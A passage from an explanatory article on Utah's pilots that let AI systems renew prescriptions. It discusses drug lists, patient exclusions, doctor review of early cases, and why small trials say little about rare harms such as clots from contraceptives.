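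Some restrictions are also more reliable than others. Software can enforce a list of drugs perfectly, because it only has to compare a name with a table. Excluding pregnant patients is harder, because some patients don't know they are pregnant. The drug list limits the damage when that exclusion fails. Small harms can also add up without any one case looking wrong, as Christiano warned. Clindamycin is an antibiotic, and heavy use of it on the skin encourages resistant bacteria, a harm that no doctor would find by checking a patient's file.

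Utah's other pilots have longer lists, so they depend more on review. Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs, including treatments for diabetes, high blood pressure and depression. According to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, doctors were to check the first 250 patients as they came in and the next 1,000 afterwards. The first 250 patients average little more than one per drug. Doctors' groups warned that the pilot put patients at risk (Fortune, 2026).

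The state has since tightened the terms. Doctronic must now complete 250 prescriptions within each group of medicines before that group can advance. Two drugs are no longer on the list: flecainide, a heart medicine that can itself cause dangerous heart rhythms, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills that can lead to dependence. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* describes a third pilot, which excludes lithium, antipsychotics and anything that needs new blood tests. In its answers to the public, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says the state is generally less willing to test a use of AI the more harm a wrong answer would do and the harder that harm would be to undo.

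A short list also leaves out drugs that some patients need. Patients with severe acne would often benefit most from quick treatment, but they still have to find a doctor. There will be pressure to add drugs. Fadul hopes to treat patients from the age of 13, and Nolla is exploring birth control. A good record with acne cream would be little evidence that an AI could prescribe birth control safely. Hormonal contraceptives that contain oestrogen cause dangerous blood clots in a few users out of every 10,000 each year. In a trial that followed 500 patients for eight weeks, probably none would have a clot, whether the AI had chosen them well or badly.
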